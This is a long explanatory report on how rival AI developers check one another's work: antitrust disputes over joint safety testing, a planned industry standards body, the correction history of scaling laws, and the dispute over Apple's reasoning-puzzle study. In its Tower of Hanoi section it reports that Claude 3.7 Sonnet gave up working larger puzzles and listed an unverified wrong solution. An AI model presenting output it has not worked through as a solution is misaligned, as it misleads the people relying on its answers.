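OpenAI disagreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane cited the airline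 industry as a precedent for competitors cooperating on safety.

Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs also cite the remarks about waivers as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

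The lawsuit is about slowing down, not testing. Customers lose something if companies agree to improve their products more slowly, but it is hard to see what they lose when two companies look for faults in each other's products. OpenAI's position therefore seems fairly strong for a contract like the one it discussed with Anthropic. It is weaker for Musk's scheme, in which a company could examine a competitor's unreleased product and complain to the government about it, and so might influence when the product comes out.

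Congress has not settled the matter. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In mid-September, Claims Journal reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing that year. The contract talks began well before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit is unlikely to explain why they failed. It could still make lawyers cautious about the next attempt, because the plaintiffs are treating a request for legal permission as a sign of guilt.

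### Lenient reports and exaggerated ones

When two companies test each other repeatedly, each knows that a harsh report may bring one in return. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could make it harder for smaller companies to compete while doing little to make models safer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that an outside checker with separate tools would report 90% of the faults it caught, which brought 72% of the first team's missed faults to light. If an unspoken truce cut that reporting rate to 30%, the figure would fall to 24%, the same as for an internal red team that shares the first team's tools. So a rival can leave quite a lot of faults unreported and still be worth having, but one that reports few of them is no better than the company's own red team.

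A rival might also exaggerate a competitor's faults. There was little sign of that in 2025, when OpenAI explained that grading errors had made Claude look worse than it was. But both companies had volunteered, and no launch depended on the results. Under Musk's scheme, a complaint could prompt the government to act against a competitor just before a launch, so the temptation to exaggerate would be much stronger.

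Publishing transcripts guards well against exaggeration, and adding testers helps against leniency. Musk had eight or nine companies in mind, and an agreement among that many to go easy on one another would collapse as soon as one of them published what it had found.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Musk cited Hollywood as a precedent because it created its own ratings system when threatened with government censorship. But a board run through the studios' trade association rates the films, rather than the studios rating one another's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning something closer to such a board.

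The plan began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. Altman and Amodei also published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, notes that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

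Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal financial regulator.

The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

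Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They had not said how the Authority would enforce its rules, and they seem not to have announced a launch by early December. In October the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary commitment, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path toward self-regulation.

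Without federal oversight, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. FINRA answers to a regulator, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. The Authority would depend on the companies it was supposed to judge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules, and that government should set binding ones.

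People who distrust the companies do not always favour a government agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing but opposes a regulator that the White House controls. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults the testers find.

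A shared body that sells no models would avoid some of the problems of rival testing. It would have no use for a company's outputs and no product that the company could criticise in return. Developers might therefore trust it, or the auditors it certifies, with unreleased models that they would not show a competitor.

The drawback is that everyone would rely on one set of standards. If those standards omit a danger, every certified auditor may miss it. Rivals use tests they developed separately, based on the weaknesses of different models. The Authority could preserve some of that variety by setting minimum standards and letting companies test one another beyond them.

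A merger of the leading developers would end testing between them, because they would no longer be rivals. The Authority could continue, but one company would pay for it. Its auditors would also have fewer differently trained models to compare.

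## How rivals and replicators corrected the scaling laws

Outsiders can test a finished model by asking it questions, but they learn almost nothing that way about whether the developer trained it well. Mistakes in training research therefore have to be found in other ways. The best-documented ones concern scaling laws, the formulas developers use to plan their largest training runs. OpenAI published an influential scaling law in 2020. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, showed in 2022 that it was a poor guide for planning them, and in 2024 a small research group called Epoch AI found a mistake in DeepMind's replacement.

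### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its developer makes it larger or trains it on more text. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the error of each, and fit the formula to the results. The error, known as the loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens of training text. These two also determine C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

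C ≈ 6ND

For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

With a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's size (N) means halving the number of tokens it trains on (D). A model that is too large for its budget trains on too little text, and one that is too small can't learn enough from the text it gets. Researchers describe the best balance with an exponent, a. The best size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is compute, and the best number of tokens grows in proportion to C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, size and text should grow at the same rate, and if a is higher, size should grow faster.

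Companies can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they experiment on small models and use these formulas to extrapolate. Mistakes are hard to notice because a badly proportioned large model still beats its smaller predecessor, and the company usually can't afford to train a better-proportioned one for comparison.

### OpenAI's advice to build bigger models

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages. They estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. A developer who followed this rule with a hundred times the compute would build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

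Competitors took the advice too. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind pointed out that developers were making their models much bigger but still training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. The table uses the paper's figures and includes Chinchilla, the model the DeepMind team built to test a different rule.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
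|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Several competing organisations had their own staff, data and computers, but they planned their models around the same mistaken published result, and for two years none of them published a correction.

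### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes on each of nine fixed budgets, and finding the best size for each budget, gave 0.49. Fitting a single formula to the losses of all the runs gave 0.46. The formula was

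L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

All three estimates were close to 0.5, so DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. This came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

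The advice had changed so much that, by DeepMind's rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's training compute on a model less than a third the size, with more than three times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23, operations. With D = 20N, compute is C ≈ 6ND = 120N². Setting this equal to GPT-3's compute gives N ≈ 51 billion and D ≈ 1 trillion.

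DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its flagship, Gopher. Its methods predicted that the best model for that compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team gave Chinchilla 70 billion. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. It cost much less to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

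The comparison is strong evidence, though it rests on a single pair of large models. DeepMind had also switched to a slightly better training algorithm and changed the mix of text, which may explain some of the improvement. These changes are unlikely to explain most of it, since the 400 smaller runs supported the same conclusion.

### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

DeepMind suspected that OpenAI's mistake came from its learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it normally falls towards the end of a run. OpenAI had used one schedule, designed for about 131 billion tokens, for every model. A model judged after far fewer tokens had not yet had its learning rate lowered, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. However, DeepMind never showed that fixing the schedule would change the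 exponent.

Two groups tested other explanations in June 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, blamed the way OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because their trends looked cleaner without it. The table adds little to a large model's parameter count, but it can have more parameters than the rest of a small model. Pearce and Song estimate that the table is about as large as the rest of the model when the rest has 10 million parameters, and about 4% as large when the rest has 1.5 billion.

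OpenAI's count therefore made small models appear to need far less compute than they did. This made them look like the best choice at low compute budgets, so the estimated best size started too low and grew too quickly as budgets rose.

Pearce and Song, of Microsoft Research and MIT, showed this with little more than arithmetic. They used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, counted the parameters as OpenAI had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

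In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. They began with an approximate copy of OpenAI's set-up and changed one thing at a time. On their main dataset, the exponent fell with each change.

| Change to the set-up | Exponent a | Best number of tokens per parameter, across budgets |
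|---|---|---|
| Approximate copy of OpenAI's method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The replication starts above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw result was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their batches were too large for small models, so they calculated what smaller batches would have achieved and lowered the figure to 0.73.

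OpenAI's formula for compute omitted the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction and is as large as the embedding table. The formula therefore understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. OpenAI's warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. This was longer than the entire best run for some small models, so those models needed extra text to get through it.

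DeepMind's explanation, the learning-rate schedule, was mostly wrong. Fitting the schedule to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the set-up that reproduced DeepMind's result used a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song's small experiment found that the schedule made little difference. But DeepMind had also remarked that most of OpenAI's models were very small, and this explained an important part of the discrepancy.

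The two 2024 studies don't entirely agree either. Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to the counting error, while in Porian and colleagues' runs it accounts for less than 40% of the exponent's total fall from 0.835 to 0.497. Porian and colleagues' study is the better guide to the proportions because its models were closer in scale to OpenAI's. Pearce and Song could not have seen the warm-up problem, since they never reproduced OpenAI's raw exponent. The two studies found the counting error by different methods, so that part of the explanation is fairly secure.

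### The mistake in DeepMind's formula

The fitted formula was the most useful of DeepMind's three methods for others, because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (April 2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and had used the formula in its own work.

DeepMind had not released its data, but it had published a chart with a coloured dot for each run. The chart's file stored each dot's exact position, which gave the model's size and compute, and its colour, which gave the loss to within about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote a program that recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. They then set aside five outliers and refitted the formula to the rest.

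| Constant | DeepMind | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent a, equal to β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 |

Epoch found three problems with DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. The published formula fitted the recovered data badly. It also implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other methods supported 20. Finally, the margins of error were far too small. DeepMind had given the exponent as between 0.454 and 0.455, while Epoch's 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's precision would have taken about 2,500 times as many runs as Epoch had, or roughly 600,000.

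Part of the poor fit came from rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's publicly available source file gives the fuller value, 0.2849. D is so large that, for a model trained on 100 billion tokens, rounding β inflates the training-text term by about 13%.

The rest came from a software mistake, which DeepMind's authors confirmed after Epoch published. The program that fits the formula keeps adjusting the constants until the next adjustment would barely improve the fit. DeepMind had given it the average mismatch per run instead of the total. With several hundred runs, each improvement looked several hundred times smaller than it was, so the program stopped too early.

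The same mistake explains the tiny margins of error. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random selections of its runs and recording how much the result changed. The program stopped early every time, close to where it had started, so the result hardly changed. Epoch's researchers have said that repeating the mistake on the recovered data gives DeepMind's published formula, which also suggests that they recovered the data well.

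The correction strengthened the case for DeepMind's main advice, because Epoch's formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. But for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data.

Epoch's version also gives a rough idea of how much compute OpenAI's original mistake wasted. For GPT-3, the formula puts the penalties for limited size and limited text at 0.06 and 0.13. With 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, they would be 0.09 and 0.08, a lower total. A well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. This is only an illustration, because the constants describe DeepMind's models and text, not OpenAI's.

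Meanwhile, other researchers had been building on the faulty formula. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that used it to weigh training costs against running costs, to estimate carbon emissions, and to choose the size of a small open model. A well-known blog post had used it to argue that developers were running out of text. Several of the affected studies were Epoch's own, so its staff had a reason to examine the formula closely. DeepMind's competitors may not have had one, since a company that only wanted the 20-to-1 rule could ignore the formula.

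### Errors in the corrections

Epoch made a small mistake of its own. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post from 28 April, describes extracting the same dots directly from the original file, which gave model sizes about 10% different from Epoch's. The blogger at first took one line on the chart to mark 40 billion parameters, and Epoch's researchers correctly replied that it marked slightly less. But Epoch's estimates of where some of the axis labels sat were inconsistent with the chart's scale. Correcting them lowered A from 482 to 370, a change smaller than the margin of error, and barely moved the exponents. Epoch's revised paper, dated 16 May, kept its original constants.

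In September 2025, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues described another oddity in DeepMind's paper in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. DeepMind lists the sizes and component dimensions of 50 models, but every size differs from the one the standard calculation gives, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues reran Epoch's code with three versions of the sizes, and the estimated optimum stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

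They also distorted the model sizes to see what would break the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor did little harm to the trend. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did much more, because it changes small models proportionally far more than large ones. OpenAI had made a similar change when it left out the embeddings.

In 2026, Epoch's method of recovering data from a chart exposed a problem at another company. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) examined the fixed-budget method, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have used. This method plots the losses of models trained with the same computing budget against their sizes, then fits a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The true curve is not a parabola, so the estimated best size can be wrong, especially if most of the models were too large or too small.

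Czech and colleagues extracted the data points from a chart in Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. When they fitted parabolas to the points, as Meta had, they reproduced Meta's published exponent exactly, so they had probably recovered the data correctly. But when they fitted the full formula directly, they found that Meta's method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated that this would waste 6.5% of the compute at the scale of the largest Llama 3, worth about $1.4 million (range $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The two methods agreed once they removed the poorly placed points.

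The loss changes slowly near the best proportions, so a 60% error in the amount of text wastes little compute. GPT-3 was much further from the best proportions, so OpenAI's mistake wasted far more. The mistakes outsiders have found since 2022 have mattered more for the science than for budgets.

### How long each correction took

| Correction | Delay after the original | What the checkers used |
|---|---|---|
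| Hoffmann and colleagues correct OpenAI's exponent | 26 months | Over 400 training runs of their own, plus a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Pearce and Song and Porian and colleagues explain OpenAI's mistake | 53 months | Published papers and modest computing power |
| Besiroglu and colleagues correct DeepMind's formula | 25 months | One chart and the paper's source file |
| Shape of Code corrects Epoch's recovered data | 11 days | The same chart and Epoch's code |
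| Schaeffer and colleagues question DeepMind's model sizes | 42 months | A published table and Epoch's code |
| Czech and colleagues find the bias in Meta's fit | Under two years | One chart |

Only DeepMind's correction needed resources on the scale of a frontier developer. OpenAI's largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. DeepMind trained models up to ten times that size, where the flaws in OpenAI's method mattered less. Porian and colleagues later got DeepMind's exponent from small models, but they knew what answer to expect. Each round of their runs used between 1/4,000 and 1/2,000 of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla alone.

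The other corrections could have come much sooner. Anyone could have recovered DeepMind's data in the week the paper appeared, and Epoch's analysis runs in a notebook in a web browser, but it took two years for someone to try. After Epoch released its code and data, a stranger found a fault within two weeks.

Both original teams had seen signs of trouble in their own results. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the amount of text should grow as C^0.54 to keep a model from overfitting, or learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Their rule had it growing only as C^0.27. They discussed this contradiction openly, but concluded that the laws would break down at some much larger scale, and speculated that the breaking point might show where models had learned all they could from text. In hindsight, the mistake was probably the rule's slow growth in text.

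DeepMind noticed that its fitted formula favoured smaller models than its other two methods did. Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably but wrongly attributed this to a slight curve in the data, which the formula handled differently. Each team found an explanation that let its result stand and moved on. After Epoch published a specific objection, DeepMind's authors traced the fault within a month. They already had the data and the code, so Epoch's main contribution was a good reason to recheck the work.

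Rivalry only partly explains the corrections. DeepMind's correction showed that its own Gopher, announced only a few months earlier, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Any organisation that spends heavily on training has a reason to find such a mistake. A merged developer would too, but it would have much less reason to publish the answer or the charts that made the later corrections possible.

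### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target for every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, stresses that the ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Companies also pay each time someone uses a model, and smaller models cost less per answer, so many developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. According to Czech and colleagues, the rule matters most for the largest models, which companies still often train close to the optimal ratio.

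Llama 3 falls between the two. Its largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which by C ≈ 6ND means about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. If Czech and colleagues are right, a model of very roughly 650 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have reached the lowest loss for that budget. Meta might still have preferred its smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

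The formula can still be improved. OpenAI's version let the effects of model size and the amount of training text interact, while DeepMind's adds them up. *Skaling* (August 2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with an interaction like OpenAI's. On one large public collection of training runs, its prediction errors were about half those of DeepMind's formula within the range of the data (0.41 against 0.77), but almost the same far outside it (2.32 against 2.46). A company planning a model larger than any before needs predictions far outside that range.

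Corrections also spread unevenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes OpenAI's mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which is closer to DeepMind's old guess than to the causes the 2024 studies found.

### Whether companies still publish enough

Every correction in this case depended on something the original team had chosen to publish. The GPT-3 calculation needs a model's size and its number of training tokens, and OpenAI published both. OpenAI gave neither in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for that model.

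*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But most of the companies scored before also did worse, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14. Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

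Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, reported the compute behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not racing to build the most capable model.

Even published research can be hard to check. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce them. They propose a checklist for authors. Checking can also depend on luck. Shape of Code points out that Epoch could recover DeepMind's data only because DeepMind had saved its chart as a drawing that stores the coordinates of each dot. With an ordinary image file, Epoch would have had to measure pixels, which is less precise.

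Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, gives outsiders limited help. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the weights don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on or the details of the smaller test runs. Those three companies averaged 30 on the index, below the overall mean.

Outsiders can still correct the general science, because universities can train small models and share the results, as Porian and colleagues did. But Meta's mistake was in its own experiments, and Czech and colleagues found it because Meta had published the chart. If a developer keeps its scaling experiments private, only its own staff can find such a mistake.

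## Apple's study of reasoning models and the researchers who found faults in it

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a study that claimed to find a limit on what reasoning models can do. Because the study tested models already on sale, outsiders could repeat it more easily than a company's private training experiments. Within a week, critics had pointed out that some of its test puzzles had no solution.

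Apple builds language models for its own devices and competes with the companies whose models it tested, but it had no reasoning model as strong as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Four of the six researchers had worked on an earlier paper about the limits of language models in mathematics. Wanting to find faults in a competitor's models can also lead a company to accept a failure without asking why it happened.

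### Four puzzles that get harder step by step

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) investigated whether reasoning models work problems out or mostly recall similar ones. They distrusted the usual maths tests because a model may have seen the questions during training. For example, models did worse on the 2025 edition of one American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. The team therefore chose four puzzles that it could make harder by adding pieces.

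| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n+1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, then rising roughly in step with n |
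| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a set order | Rises roughly in step with n |

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. For comparison, the team ran Claude with reasoning switched off and DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Every model had to list all its moves, which a simulator then replayed, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

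On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks.

Two other results seemed stranger. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the full method for solving Tower of Hanoi also did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

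### The crossings that had no solution

Apple's River Crossing puzzles used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across, but Apple also tested puzzles with six or more pairs, and the simulator marked every attempt at those wrong.

Opus and Lawsen (2025) made this objection on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, citing a 2018 paper on the mathematics of such puzzles. A model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would have scored the same as one that listed illegal moves. Opus and Lawsen wrote as though models had recognised the impossible cases, but gave no example.

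Apple could have found the problem itself with a short program. With six pairs there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^13, or 8,192, positions, which a computer can search almost instantly. Apple's simulator checked whether each move was legal, but evidently nobody had checked whether a legal solution existed. As with OpenAI's jailbreak grader, an automatic score hid a fault that a person reading a few answers might have noticed.

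Apple later revised its paper and dropped all river crossings with six or more pairs, explaining that these need a boat for four, which makes the puzzle a poor test of planning. It did not say outright that the earlier versions had been unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues also argue that the main finding survives, because most models already failed with three pairs. That is fair, since accuracy had collapsed before the puzzles became impossible.

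Apple's suspicion about recall has some support. Lawrence Chan of METR reports in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that models seem to do much better on the three-pair puzzle under its traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it is about actors and agents.

### Whether the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long

The second objection was that Apple had asked for answers longer than the models could write. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list alone is about 330,000 tokens long, five times the limit Apple set for Claude. On the same assumption, the largest puzzle that fits within that limit has 12 disks.

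However, the models were already failing at eight disks, which needs 255 moves and perhaps 2,500 tokens. Opus and Lawsen could blame the token limit only because they assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every move. On that assumption, the length grows with the square of the number of moves, and eight disks would take about 325,000 tokens. But Apple asked for a complete list with each solution a model considered, not with each move. Opus and Lawsen also made an arithmetic error, since their formula gives a limit of six disks for Claude, not the seven or eight they reported. A revised version of the rebuttal corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

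Chan found better evidence by rerunning the test and reading the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct general method. It then listed a wrong solution without working through it. The model had stopped trying to solve the puzzle by hand, which explains why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. Apple had called this result counterintuitive and treated it as a sign of a basic limit.

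Apple replied that the errors come too early for length to be the cause. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The ten-disk figure is weak evidence, because a model that has stopped working through the puzzle and is just filling in a list may well make an early error. The eight-disk figure is stronger, because Claude was still working through the puzzle at that size.

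Apple's scoring also makes a gradual weakness look like a sudden collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A model that makes an error on average once in every 150 moves would do about as well, and the same error rate would give 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The model's reasoning stays the same in this example, but puzzles with more disks give it more chances to make an error. Real models are less regular. Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which a constant error rate would not predict.

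Apple also reran R1 without random word choice, and it failed slightly sooner. That rules out randomness as the main cause, but a model without it can still make mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi result still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred simple steps without an error. That is a real weakness, but much narrower than a general barrier to reasoning.

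Opus and Lawsen tried to show that the models understood the puzzle by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, and Apple had already found that models given the method still could not carry it out. Opus and Lawsen also said they had tested "the same models" as Apple, but only one of their four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. They admitted that they had run too few trials for firm statistics.

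### A rebuttal written as a joke

"C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, listed as first author with Anthropic as its affiliation. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. RCR Wireless first presented the paper as Anthropic's official answer to Apple in *Anthropic fires back*, and later corrected the article.

Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as satire. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces passages in which he recalls hearing from a researcher who regularly reviews conference submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. The Decoder reports that he told readers it was "kind of scary" to see it go viral.

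The paper contained other mistakes besides the token sums. Chan pointed out that it put Blocks World in a much harder class of problems than it belongs in, although anyone can check a solution quickly. The paper's reference list gives Apple's study the catalogue number of DeepSeek's report on R1. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for comments, so AI models from three companies had worked on the text and these errors remained.

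Sceptics of AI used the joke to dismiss the criticism altogether. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks fail on problems unlike those in their training, called the rebuttal "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and concluded that Apple's paper was basically correct. He was right about the errors, and eight disks is indeed a modest number. But the objection that six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three was also correct. Readers who judged that objection by who they thought had written it, whether Anthropic's experts or a prankster, were likely to misjudge it.

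### The replication in Madrid

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, first published in July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at a robotics centre of the Spanish National Research Council tried to settle the dispute by experiment. They ran Apple's prompts, with small changes, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each puzzle.

To test the objection about length, they broke Tower of Hanoi into stages. The model produced only the next few moves, and each new request started from the position it had reached. Even with these short answers, the model failed consistently from about eight disks. They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worked worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress.

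This is the best evidence that Apple was partly right, but it has a weakness. The stages removed one difficulty but may have added another, because a model that starts from a half-solved position has to work out how far along it is, while a model writing one continuous list does not.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were those with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, which have few valid solutions.

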